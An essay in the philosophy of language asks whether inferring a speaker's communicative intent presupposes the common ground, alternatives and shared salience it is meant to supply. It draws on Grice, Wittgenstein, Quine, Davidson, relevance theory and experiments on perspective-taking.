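# Whether modelling communicative intent presupposes the shared salience it was meant to supply

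## Reading a speaker's intention, and the gap it is meant to close

A person who speaks, points or demonstrates usually wants to produce some effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that they want this. Philosophers of language call this a communicative intention, and Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on it in the 1950s. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists later turned the idea into an account of learning, in which a learner who asks what the speaker or teacher meant can learn more from a word or gesture than one who only records it. How much this account explains depends on what the learner has to know before asking.

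Reading a person's intention is meant to close the interpretive gap, which is the distance between what a learner observes and what the person meant by it. In a simple case, someone points at a blue ball and says a word the listener has never heard. The word could mean "ball", "blue", "round", "toy" or "rubber", or it could be the name of that particular ball. Actions without words can be just as ambiguous. If a demonstrator walks round a lawn instead of across it, an onlooker trying to learn how to behave there could think that the grass is off limits, that it is wet, that the demonstrator likes the flower beds along the edge, or that the long way round was the point of the walk.

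More examples of the same kind need not narrow it. In the usual probabilistic picture the learner starts with a set of candidate readings (the hypothesis space) and a probability for each one before any evidence comes in (the prior). An observation $d$ then shifts the odds between two readings according to how well each of them predicted it:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid d)}{P(h_2\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid h_1)}{P(d\mid h_2)}\times\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

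On a wet morning, "keep off the grass" and "keep your shoes dry" predict a walk round the lawn equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a hundred identical walks would leave the odds at their prior value. A walk on a dry day would separate the two readings, provided the learner has both in mind and notices that the day is dry.

Some repetition carries information. Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe a case from the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum in which a learner hears "fep" for four white dogs with black spots and for no other dog. The learner should start to suspect that the word means Dalmatian. If one dog in twenty were a Dalmatian, four dogs drawn at random would all be Dalmatians about once in 160,000 tries. But the inference assumes that the examples were a random sample of feps, and it doesn't help the learner choose between readings that cover exactly the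 same cases.

### Pointing at nuts and rabbits

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) gives the classic statement of the problem for pointing, which is that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case". An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing at something and saying the word. (Ostension, more broadly, is showing something in a way that makes clear one means to show it.) In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher points at two nuts and says that this is called "two". He grants that the definition is perfectly exact, but a beginner may still take "two" as the name of this group of nuts. If the teacher had wanted to name the group, the beginner might have taken the name for a number. Even a person's name could be taken for the name of a colour or a point of the compass.

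As Wittgenstein puts it, the place for a word must already be there. Adding "number" to say "This *number* is called 'two'" helps only someone who already understands "number", which needs its own explanation. Similarly, "That is called 'sepia'" helps someone who already knows the word names a colour, and "This is the king" tells a chess beginner how to use the piece only if they know what a piece in a game is.

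In section 33 an objector says that the learner needs no such mastery and only has to guess whether the teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. Grice's followers would later offer more or less the same remedy. Wittgenstein replies by asking what pointing to the colour, as opposed to the shape, consists in. Somebody attending to the blue of a vase may hold up a hand to hide the outline, or stare and try to remember where they saw that blue before, but none of these things happens every time. Even if a teacher always followed the outline with his eyes when defining "circle", and the hearer saw the eyes move and felt what the teacher felt, the hearer could still go on to use the word differently. Whether the teacher pointed to the shape depends on the circumstances, on what came before and after.

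People still read intentions constantly, but they do so within practices they already know. Wittgenstein rejects the idea that such reading could come before those practices. The *Philosophical Investigations* opens with Augustine's recollection of learning to talk by watching his elders' faces, eyes and movements, which showed what they intended. Wittgenstein objects that this describes the child as if he had come to a strange country already having a language, only not this one. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, reads these passages as arguing that naming presupposes too much skill with language to be the foundation of that skill.

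In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines a linguist who has to translate a wholly unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit scurries by, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents, which also requires guessing which sounds mean yes and no. Even if the guess passes every test, the word might still apply to brief stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts. More pointing would not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of one and a part of one. The linguist would need to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, or whether there are one or two of them, but does not yet know the language well enough to ask.

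In practice the linguist settles on whole rabbits anyway. Quine explains, in a passage reprinted in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, that the linguist assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short general term for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. Quine went on to argue that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. The problem of reading intentions needs only the much weaker claim that the behaviour a learner has actually seen fits several readings. The linguist's solution matters here because it assumes that the other person finds the same things worth naming.

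### Grice on meaning and cooperation

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice called the second kind of meaning "nonnatural" and asked what sort of intention lies behind it.

For Grice, roughly, a person means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience by way of the audience's recognising that intention. His examples show why weaker conditions are not enough. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief. Making the intention plain is not enough either. Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, openly wanting her to believe that John is dead, but the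 head alone convinces her. Similarly, a photograph of Mr X's wife with an over-familiar Mr Y would inform Mr X just as well if he came across it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene works only if he thinks somebody is trying to tell him something and is not just doodling. "Utterance" includes gestures, so a policeman who stops a car by waving means something by it, while one who stops it by standing in the road does not.

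By this test, the demonstrator at the lawn may mean nothing by the walk if the aim was only to get to the other side. A demonstrator who first catches the onlooker's eye and then steps round the edge with exaggerated care probably does mean something. The definition specifies what the onlooker has to find but gives very little guidance on how to find it. Grice says only briefly that when an utterance could carry more than one intention, people look to the context and ask which intention would fit the speaker's evident purpose. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire would not want a bicycle pump.

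Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, supplied more of the method. Conversation is for the most part a joint undertaking with an accepted purpose or direction, and the cooperative principle tells each party to contribute what that purpose requires at the stage the talk has reached. More specific maxims fall into four groups, and since Grice regarded talk as one variety of rational action among others, each group has a counterpart in ordinary shared work:

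- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A helper at a car repair who sees that the job needs four screws should hand over four, and not two or six.
- **Quality:** say nothing one believes false or lacks evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. Nobody mixing a cake expects a good book at that moment, or even an oven cloth, though the oven cloth may be welcome later.
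- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. A partner should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following the principle can work out things the words do not state. Grice called these implicatures. In his best-known example a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says that Mr X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly, and there it stops. The reader can reason as follows:

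1. The tutor is not refusing to cooperate, since in that case he need not have written.
2. Mr X is his pupil, so he could say more, and he knows that the reader wants more.
3. He must therefore want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
4. That supposition holds up only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy.
5. He knows that the reader can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so this is what he is conveying.

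The letter never mentions philosophical ability. The reader learns about it from what the tutor could have written and did not.

### Why a helpful choice tells more

Modelling communicative intent seems to close the interpretive gap because it gives a learner a second source of evidence. A literal learner uses only what an utterance or demonstration is consistent with, or what ordinary goal-seeking would produce. A pragmatic learner also asks why a cooperative agent chose that utterance or demonstration over others, and so can learn from the options the agent did not choose.

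Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give an example with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. A speaker who can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat" says "my friend has glasses". A literal listener considers both faces with glasses equally likely. A pragmatic listener reasons that the speaker would have mentioned the hat if the friend wore one, and so considers the face with glasses only more likely. People tend to share that intuition, and Goodman and Frank turn the reasoning into a probabilistic model in which listener and speaker reason about each other.

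The same holds for examples and demonstrations. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues point out that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable as random draws, with replacement, from a finite stock of even numbers. As lessons, they are very different. Someone shown three twos will probably conclude that "even" means the number 2. That conclusion is justified if a helpful teacher picked the examples, because a teacher with the even numbers in mind would have varied them.

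Ho and colleagues also tested whether people demonstrate in this way, using a task much like the lawn. Participants crossed a grid to a goal. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be harmless or cost points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. Participants who knew the rules and only had to do the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from watching them went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe colours when white was available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. These routes were inefficient ways to reach the goal but communicated the rules very well. Even a standard learning algorithm that treats every path as mere goal-seeking learned more from them than from the efficient routes. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the teacher's effort alone, without the learner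 reasoning about intentions.

Changing who picks the examples, while keeping the examples the same, shows what the learner contributes. Xu and Tenenbaum taught people the word "wug", which could mean circles with lines in them or only the blue ones. According to *Sampling assumptions*, a teaching text on such models, learners were much more likely to settle on the narrower meaning when the teacher had picked the objects than when the learners had. Lewis and Frank repeated the comparison in five experiments, and the pooled results showed the same effect, though smaller than in the original. The effect seems to be real, but people are probably less sensitive to a teacher's choices than the original result suggested.

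Reading so much into a teacher's choice can limit what a learner discovers. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found that children who had been taught about a toy wasted less effort on irrelevant actions but were also less likely to discover anything new about it. This is what we would expect if learners take a teacher's silence as evidence that there is nothing more to find.

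Designers of AI systems have applied the idea to machines that must learn what a person wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) compare a literal robot, which interprets a person's actions as those of an expert working alone, with a pragmatic robot, which interprets each action as a deliberate cue. In their block-building example, a literal robot that starts out confident enough of the wrong shape can end up building it whatever the person does, while the pragmatic robot avoids this mistake.

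### What the inference may need

Grice wrote that a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The hearer also relies on the fact or supposition that all of this is available to both parties, and that both know or assume it is. Grice admitted that the maxim "be relevant" concealed problems he found "exceedingly difficult".

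The reader of the reference letter needs three things to work out what its writer means. The first is common ground. Reader and writer both assume that such letters are supposed to discuss philosophical ability, and each assumes the other knows this. Common ground is more than two people having the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with a woman who announces a visit to two friends. If she emails them separately, each knows she is coming, but only a joint email makes it common ground. The reader also needs a set of relevant alternatives, which are the sentences about philosophy that the tutor could have written but didn't. Finally, there must be shared salience, meaning that the missing sentence has to stand out to both reader and writer. The letter also doesn't mention Mr X's handwriting or height, but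 nobody draws a conclusion from that.

A learner facing the blue ball or the lawn may lack all three. The question is whether the learner can get them by working out what the other person meant, or must already have them to start working that out.

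## The argument that intention reading presupposes what it should supply

According to the presupposition argument, a learner must have the common ground, the alternatives and the shared salience before starting to ask what anybody meant. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour alone leaves the intended reading open.
2. Pragmatic inference narrows the readings by comparing what a person did with what they could have done instead, on the assumption that they were trying to be relevant.
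3. To make the comparison, the learner needs a list of possible readings, a list of the alternatives the person passed over, and a ranking of both.
4. The comparison leads to the right reading only if the learner's lists and rankings roughly match the speaker's.
5. The inference uses these lists and rankings but does not produce them.
6. So a learner who lacks them inherits the interpretive gap. Instead of not knowing what the person meant, the learner does not know what the person would have thought of doing.

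*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) illustrates the inference with a friend's empty glass. If you happen to notice the glass, you might conclude that she may like another drink. If she waves it at you, you can conclude that she would like one, because she has gone out of her way to get your attention and must think it worth your while. But you have also assumed that people wave empty glasses to ask for drinks. The wave alone does not rule out that she was showing you a crack in the rim.

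### Objections to the premises

One answer to premise 1 is to keep watching until something separates the readings, as a dry day would at the lawn. This works in general only if every pair of rival readings predicts different behaviour in some situation and the learner is there to see it. Quine thought that some rivals predict the same behaviour in every situation. Those are probably the least worrying for a learner who only wants to predict what people will do, since choosing wrongly between them would not change the predictions. But the premise needs only rivals that the learner's observations have not yet separated, and there are plenty of those.

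One objection to premise 2 is that people may not understand each other by comparing anything. Elder's 2024 survey, *Pragmatic Inference*, describes the philosopher François Recanati's view that hearers work out what a speaker said by automatic association, a process "as direct as perception". On this view, they reason about the speaker's beliefs and intentions only to work out implicatures. Someone who hears "He's a snake" simply thinks of a devious man. If Recanati is right, premise 2 is false of much everyday understanding. But to help the learner, automatic association would also have to lead a hearer who did not share the speaker's associations to the speaker's reading. A hearer who associated snakes with healing would arrive at a different reading just as directly.

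Premise 3 also seems unrealistic in supposing that hearers keep lists in mind. In Wilson and Sperber's account, a hearer instead tries out interpretations in the order in which they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. This does not refute the premise, because the hearer never considers the later interpretations, so the order determines the result as the ranking was supposed to. Hearers also still rely on alternatives the speaker could have chosen. If a colleague tells you that she has already written a third of her paper, you will conclude that she has not written half, because she would have said so.

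One objection to premise 4 is that people often communicate well enough without a close match. Elder discusses a recorded conversation about whether a tennis coach called Ian can take on a mortgage. One speaker says "if he has good rates, good bank rates, and he's got a steady job" and trails off. The other replies, "That's true." The first speaker could have been about to say that Ian could afford the payments, or that he shouldn't worry, but may not have had either in mind. Agreement on the general drift was enough. The objection succeeds wherever the range of acceptable readings is wide enough for two people with different lists to each choose one within it. That is common in conversation, but the range is much narrower for a learner who has to decide whether a new word means "ball" or "blue".

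The argument depends mostly on premise 5. The obvious objection is that people learn what stands out for others by talking to them. After a misunderstanding, a hearer may realise that the speaker cares more about colour than shape and interpret the next remark differently, so inference has produced that part of the ranking. But the hearer already needed some ranking to interpret the correction. A learner could treat the ranking as another unknown and infer it along with the message, but would then need starting probabilities for the different rankings. For the objection to succeed in general, these would have to be so weak that almost any learner could be expected to have them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert also argued that rationality alone gives nobody a reason to choose the option that stands out, which is some reason to doubt that reasoning can create salience from nothing.

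Wilson and Sperber have a different explanation of why people's rankings agree. They think that human minds evolved to pick out whatever promises the most worthwhile conclusions for the least effort, and that because everyone has this tendency, people can to some extent predict what others will notice and what they will infer from it. If they are right, premise 5 is true, because evolution supplied the ranking and the inference only uses it. But then the conclusion is not much of a problem for human learners, who already have the ranking. It could still be a serious problem for a learner whose attention works differently.

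### Circularity, regress and dependence

Even someone who accepts all five premises can disagree about how much damage they do. The claim that a learner needs shared input could mean three things:

- **Circularity:** the input is the very thing the learner wants to find out.
- **Regress:** the learner can infer the input, but each such inference needs a shared input of its own.
- **Dependence:** the learner needs some shared input, but it may be much more general than what the learner gets out.

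Suppose that, in a very simple lesson, a teacher holds up a blue ball and says "tam", which is her word for blue. A learner who concludes that "tam" must mean blue because the teacher wants to name the colour is reasoning in a circle, since what the teacher wants to name is what the learner had to work out.

A more careful learner looks for a clue. The teacher has put a hand round the ball to hide its outline, and the learner takes this to mean that the shape doesn't matter. This is not circular, because the learner has used a gesture to find out something about a word. But the gesture could also mean that the ball is fragile, or that the teacher doesn't want anyone to take it. If the learner can choose between these readings only by interpreting another clue, and that clue only by interpreting yet another, there is a regress. It would stop at the first clue that teacher and learner both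 took in the same way without having to interpret it.

Now suppose the teacher has a red ball, a blue cube and a red cube on the table as well. She picks up the blue ball and the blue cube together and says "tam" again. If she had meant "ball", she would have done better to pick up the two balls, so the learner settles on "blue". To infer this, the learner has to sort the objects by colour and shape, not by weight or distance from the window. The learner also has to see that other pairs were available and assume that the teacher saw this too. None of that is knowledge about "tam", and it would be just as useful for learning the word for red or for cube, so the lesson is not circular. If people sort by colour and shape without being told to, there is no regress either. The lesson still depends on something shared, because a learner who noticed only weight would see no reason for the teacher's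 choice of objects.

Wittgenstein's beginner, who needs "number" to learn "two", depends on shared input in the same way. How much this matters varies with how specific the input is. To take invented numbers, "tam" might have 1,024 equally likely readings, which the shared habit of sorting by colour and shape cuts to four and the teacher's choice of objects then cuts to one. That takes ten halvings, eight supplied by the shared habit and two by reading the teacher's intention. An inference can therefore be sound and still account for only a small part of the narrowing.

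### Grice's circle

The linguist Stephen Levinson named this circularity "Grice's circle" in 2000. On Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from what the speaker said. But to know what the speaker said, the hearer must first settle who "he" refers to, which sense an ambiguous word has and how to fill in whatever the speaker left out. Hearers seem to do this with the same kind of reasoning they use to work out implicatures. Levinson concludes that "what is said seems both to determine and to be determined by implicature" (quoted in Devitt 2019, *A methodological flaw?*).

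One standard example is the request "Take these three plates to those three people over there", made when a set of four plates is nearby. As Capone (2006) explains in *On Grice's circle*, Levinson's view is that "three" strictly means "at least three", so it also fits the set of four. The hearer therefore needs the implicature "exactly three" to know which plates the speaker is talking about. Yet implicatures are supposed to come only after the hearer knows what the speaker has said.

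Capone adds an example from one of his own conversations. A woman who lives up a hill in Reggio Calabria complained that she had sat in traffic for three quarters of an hour on the way to the harbour, although it was "only ten minutes' walk" from her house. He understood her to mean the walk down, since the walk back up takes eighteen minutes and her remark would have been false in that direction. He could work this out because they had been talking about her trip to the harbour and he knew about the hill.

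Capone accepts that some circles are harmless, but he thinks this one would be serious because a hearer has to start somewhere. He proposes to escape it by distinguishing two kinds of inferred meaning. A speaker can take back an ordinary implicature. Someone who says that John and Mary went to bed, for example, can add that they didn't share a bed. But the person who asked for the three plates cannot add that there may be more than three without leaving the hearer unsure which plates to take. Capone calls inferred meanings of the second kind explicatures, a term from relevance theory, and argues that they become part of what the speaker said. Later implicatures can then build on the completed statement, however the hearer arrived at it.

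This is a reasonable way to classify meanings, but it explains less about how a hearer gets started. The hearer has to complete a statement in a way that avoids impossible or implausible readings, and Capone agrees that this relies on context and background knowledge. He gives a good example of what happens when the context is not shared. John is worrying about a cut on his arm when Plato walks in, reading aloud from one of his own books, and tells him, "You are not going to die because you are immortal". Plato means that John will live for ever. He is so absorbed in his book that he hasn't noticed the cut, which is the first thing anybody else in the room would connect with the remark.

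Devitt denies that there is a circle. He thinks the word "determine" covers two different relations. What the speaker has in mind fixes what she said, whereas the hearer only discovers it by reasoning. On this view, the hearer first infers what the speaker said, then infers the implicature from that. Using the same type of inference for both steps does not make the process circular.

Devitt's reply works well when the steps can be put in order, but sometimes a hearer seems to use what a speaker is probably implying to work out what she said. Wilson and Sperber give the example of Peter, who asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her. Mary answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects her to explain why John hasn't paid. It occurs to him that forgetting to go to a financial bank can leave a person without the money to repay a debt. That gives him the explanation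 he expected, provided that "he" is John and "bank" does not mean a riverbank. The explanation also narrows what Mary said, since she must mean a bank where John has an account and would have gone to withdraw money. Peter develops his ideas of what Mary said and what she implied together, and can use each to correct the other. Wilson and Sperber call this "mutual parallel adjustment".

Adjustment of this kind need not be viciously circular. The equations $x = 10 - y$ and $y = x - 2$ each give one unknown in terms of the other, but together they have exactly one solution, $x = 6$ and $y = 4$. A fixed point is a solution in which all the parts agree with each other. Parikh, who analyses language with game theory, uses a fixed-point principle to reconcile Frege's seemingly conflicting ideas that sentences get their meaning from their words and that words have meaning only in the context of a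 sentence.

However, mutual adjustment does not always have a single solution. If the second equation were $y = 10 - x$, it would only repeat the first, and any two numbers that add up to ten would do. Peter could be in a similar position. Suppose he believes that John keeps his savings in a tin buried beside the river. Then "John forgot to go to the riverbank, so he couldn't pay" hangs together just as well as the ordinary reading. In probabilistic terms, let $u$ be Mary's words, $e$ what she said and $i$ what she implied. Peter can weigh each pair of $e$ and $i$ as a whole:

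$$P(e,i\mid u)\propto P(u\mid e,i)\,P(e,i)$$

Peter does not have to settle $e$ before $i$, so his reasoning is not circular. But if both pairs would have led Mary to use the same words, her words leave the odds between them unchanged, just as the hundred wet-day walks did at the lawn. Which pair he favours then depends only on $P(e,i)$, how likely he thought each pair was before she spoke. He will understand Mary only if she has a fair idea of what he thought likely. The reply to Grice's circle therefore leaves intention reading dependent on shared input.

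### Davidson on doing without a shared system

Davidson argues in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* that this shared input need not include even a language, though it is natural to think it must. The title is a remark by Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". People easily understand slips like this one. They see that the speaker can't intend the usual meaning, and they use the similar sound to find the right words.

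Davidson describes this using two "theories", his term for ways of interpreting a speaker that nobody has to be able to state. A hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and the hearer's passing theory is how the hearer does interpret the utterance. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends the hearer to use. Mrs Malaprop's hearer starts with a prior theory on which "epitaphs" means epitaphs, and ends with a passing theory on which it means epithets.

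Communication succeeds when the passing theories of speaker and hearer coincide. But nobody could have learned the passing theory beforehand, because it covers only this utterance on this occasion, and the two parties usually don't share a prior theory. Davidson concludes that there is "no such thing as a language", if a language is, as many philosophers and linguists have supposed, a system of conventions that speakers learn and then apply. *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* argues that he should have gone further, because slips and nicknames also undermine the idea that a systematic theory could describe what words mean.

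Davidson's argument counts against premise 4, at least if that premise requires speaker and hearer to match before they start. He thinks that their starting points will usually be very different, however far back one goes, and that they need only converge as they talk. He keeps something very like premise 3. On his account, a hearer arrives at a passing theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom" from a private vocabulary and grammar, knowledge of how people get their points across, and rules of thumb about which departures from the dictionary are most likely. Those rules of thumb rank the possible readings. He also doesn't say that inference alone could produce all of this, so premise 5 survives too.

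Davidson also needs the speaker to have some idea of what the hearer can work out. When Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" to Alice, he cannot mean "there's a nice knockdown argument for you", as he claims to, because he knows that she has no way of telling. After a critic compared the philosopher Keith Donnellan's views to Humpty Dumpty's, Donnellan said in his reply that if he ended it with the same sentence, readers would understand him to mean a knockdown argument. Davidson agrees that Donnellan could mean this, because readers have the background they need, Donnellan knows they have it, they know he knows, "etc." The words can take on a new meaning because Donnellan and his readers already have so much else as common ground.

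Mrs Malaprop is a harder case for the presupposition argument, because she doesn't realise that she has said anything unusual and so makes no allowance for it. But her hearer still needs some sense of what a person in her position would want to talk about in order to correct "epitaphs" to "epithets". So premise 4 probably survives in a version that lets speaker and hearer disagree about what a word means, provided they agree well enough about what would be worth saying.

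Davidson did not mean his account to cover someone who has yet to acquire that sense. He assumes an interpreter who has "a mature set of concepts" and is already familiar with communication, and he sets aside the learning of a first language, which he calls an infinitely difficult problem. He comes closer to that problem in an essay on first-person authority, where he imagines two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate on their own. He says the best the speaker can do is to apply sounds consistently to "objects and situations he believes are apparent to his hearer". Although the two share no words, the speaker still has to be right about what the other person will notice.

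## Whether the inference needs common ground

The "etc." in Davidson's account of Donnellan stands for further levels of knowing what the other knows, with no obvious end. Several philosophers have thought that communication requires all of these levels. If they are right, premise 4 is too weak. It requires only a rough match in what speaker and hearer think worth saying, but each would also have to know about the match and know that the other knew.

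### Three definitions

Let *p* be the fact that a reference for a philosophy job ought to discuss philosophy. For one of the two parties, the first three levels are:

1. I know that *p*.
2. I know that you know that *p*.
3. I know that you know that I know that *p*.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer said in 1972 that two people mutually know *p* when each knows *p*, each knows that the other knows *p*, each knows that the other knows that they know *p*, and so on without end.

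Robert Stalnaker's definition of common ground has the same structure but uses acceptance instead of knowledge, because two people can hold a conversation on the assumption that Napoleon was Greek, which is false and so cannot be known. To accept a proposition *p* is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, which usually but not always involves believing it. The proposition is common ground when everyone accepts it, everyone accepts that everyone accepts it, and so on.

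David Lewis's 1969 version uses reasons to believe instead of states of mind. On his account, a situation makes *p* common knowledge if everyone in it has reason to believe that they are in it, if it gives everyone reason to believe that the others have that reason too, and if it gives everyone reason to believe *p*. Lewis derived reasons to believe at every level from these conditions and some extra premises about people's "rationality, inductive standards, and background information". Nobody has to form all the beliefs they have reason to form, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people will probably stop after the first few.

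Schiffer's version is harder to defend as psychology. He suggested that most of the levels are implicit, just as an Oxford don knows, without having thought about it, that his grandmother was never married to Mussolini. But the don would agree to that immediately if asked, while hardly anyone would do the same for the seventy-sixth level of "I know that you know".

### Why a few levels might not be enough

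The obvious response is to stop at level two or three. The best-known argument against doing so comes from the psychologists Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*. Earlier that day they read a newspaper together which listed *A Day at the Races*, and a later edition corrected the listing. What happens next depends on who saw the correction:

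- **Only Ann saw it.** She knows which film is on, but Bob will think of *A Day at the Races*.
- **Bob saw it and circled it, and Ann later found his circle.** She now knows that he knows. But he has no idea that she has seen the late edition, so he will probably take her to mean the old film.
- **Ann marked the correction, then watched unobserved as Bob found her mark.** Now she also knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob thinks she believes he is still going by the early edition. He could conclude that she expects him to think of *A Day at the Races*, and so that this is the film she is asking about.

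The next case involves a mirror. The same method can produce, for any finite number of levels, a case in which all of them hold and the next one fails. Yet Ann can ask her question in a few seconds, which leaves no time to check an infinite list.

The argument is about what would entitle Ann to expect success. A real Bob might not go wrong in the later cases, since he may simply think of the film that is actually on. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally reason in this way. They remark that anything beyond the fourth level "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also cite a study in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could deal with the third level, although children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" correctly much of the time.

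### Seeing the candle together

Clark and Marshall propose that people look for evidence that would support every level at once. If Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them and each sees the other looking at it, Ann needs to assume only that they are looking at the same time, that Bob is attending to what he sees, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she would draw in his place. Because she could then work out as many levels as she liked, she doesn't need to work out any. Clark and Marshall call such shortcuts copresence heuristics.

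Weaker evidence can also establish common ground, but it requires stronger assumptions. If Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday" and Bob understands her, the candle is now present in the conversation. She can then mention "the wick" if they both belong to a community where everyone knows that candles have wicks. Even strangers can rely on what everyone in such a community knows, once they have established that they both belong to it.

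The hearer doesn't need all the common ground before the speaker speaks. Ann can say "Please pass the salt" to someone who hasn't noticed any salt, and her request makes him look for it. A visitor to a new town can wonder aloud where "the city hall" is, because visitor and hearer both know what town they are in and that towns of that size usually have one. These cases count somewhat against the presupposition argument, because speaking produces some of the common ground that the hearer needs. But in each case the new item depends on something both people already had.

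In the candle case, the heuristics clearly take it for granted that both people find the same thing noticeable. Bob could be attending to the table and thinking about a wax stain, and Ann's assumption about his attention has to rule that out. The heuristics depend even more on the assumption that he would draw the same conclusions. Lewis's proof depends on something similar, since a situation that gives Ann a reason to believe *p* will give Bob the same reason only if he has similar inductive standards, and Ann needs reason to think he does.

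In Wittgenstein's example of the two nuts, teacher and beginner can look at the nuts together, each fully aware of the other, and it will be common ground that there are nuts on the table. It may still not be common ground that their number is what matters. Copresence explains how two people who pick out the same features can come to know that they have both done so, but not why they pick out the same ones.

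### Doing without the full list

Wilson and Sperber reject mutual knowledge partly because nobody could check an infinite series in the time it takes to understand a remark. That is a weak reason, since a single piece of evidence can stand in for the series. They replace mutual knowledge with mutual manifestness. A fact is manifest to a person who is able, at that moment, to represent it and accept it as true or probably true, whether or not they actually think of it. If a phone is ringing in a room with two people in it, the ringing is manifest to both, and so is the fact that the other can hear it, without either having to form a series of beliefs about the other's beliefs.

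The inference requires two people whose senses and powers of inference are similar enough for the same facts to be manifest to both. Since many facts are manifest to anyone at any time, something must also lead both people to think of the same ones. Wilson and Sperber use relevance to explain this, so their theory still requires shared salience, but in a different part.

Simons drops the requirement for a different reason. Someone who says "My sister's dog ate my notes" takes it for granted that she has a sister and that the sister has a dog. A colleague who has never heard of the sister is unlikely to object, even though the standard view requires such presuppositions to be common ground already. Linguists call the hearer's adjustment accommodation. Irene Heim, quoted in Fraurud (1990), describes the hearer as keeping something like a file of cards on the things under discussion, and adding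 enough information to fill the gap when a phrase calls for a missing card. In *Presupposition without common ground*, Simons argues that an utterance's presuppositions are whatever a hearer must take the speaker to accept in order to see her as fully cooperative. The hearer need not have accepted them beforehand.

The speaker and hearer still rely on a shared idea of what a cooperative remark would be. Accommodation also works most smoothly for things that both find ordinary. "My sister's submarine" would probably stop the conversation, and a hearer from somewhere without pet dogs might react the same way to the original sentence.

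The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further and argues that people do not in general have common knowledge. His argument, given here roughly and with invented numbers, starts from small differences in how things look to different people. A ship's mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Ann, and she can't rule out that it looks a centimetre shorter to Bob. If it did look 299 centimetres tall to him, he couldn't rule out that it looked 298 to her. After 200 such steps, we reach a case in which the mast looks 100 centimetres tall to one of them, and that person would not know that it was taller than a metre. So Ann and Bob lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than a metre, because it fails at around the two-hundredth level, even though both can see at a glance that the mast is that tall.

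Ann and Bob can still talk easily about the tall mast. If Lederman is right, the infinite list cannot be what makes this possible. But the mast does look about the same to both of them, and each correctly expects this.

### What listeners do in the moment

Experiments have mostly tested whether listeners use what they know about a speaker's point of view while they are still working out what a phrase refers to. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) sat 20 participants one at a time in front of a 16-slot grid of everyday objects. A "director" on the other side, secretly working for the experimenters, told them what to move. The director couldn't see into some of the slots. When he asked for "the small candle", the participant could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director, so he must have meant the middle-sized one.

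Participants often looked at the smallest candle anyway. They looked at objects like it for 420 milliseconds on average, compared with 178 when the slot contained something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object (0.7 by the median), and on 23% of trials they reached for the wrong one, which never happened in the control condition. In a second experiment, 40 new participants put the objects into the closed slots themselves but still reached for the hidden object on 20% of trials.

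Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes start from their own point of view and use mutual knowledge to correct the result. They accepted that mutual knowledge might also make people somewhat less likely to consider a hidden object at all. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger (2018), in *Joint inferences of speakers' beliefs and referents based on how they speak*, object that people often talk about things they can't currently see, so a glance at a closed slot need not be egocentric. Sikos and Tomlinson, in *What Do You Know?*, measured brain responses and found no sign that a hidden rival confused listeners about what the speaker meant, which suggests that some of the glances are mere distraction. Distraction explains less convincingly why people picked up and moved the hidden object on 17% of trials in the first experiment.

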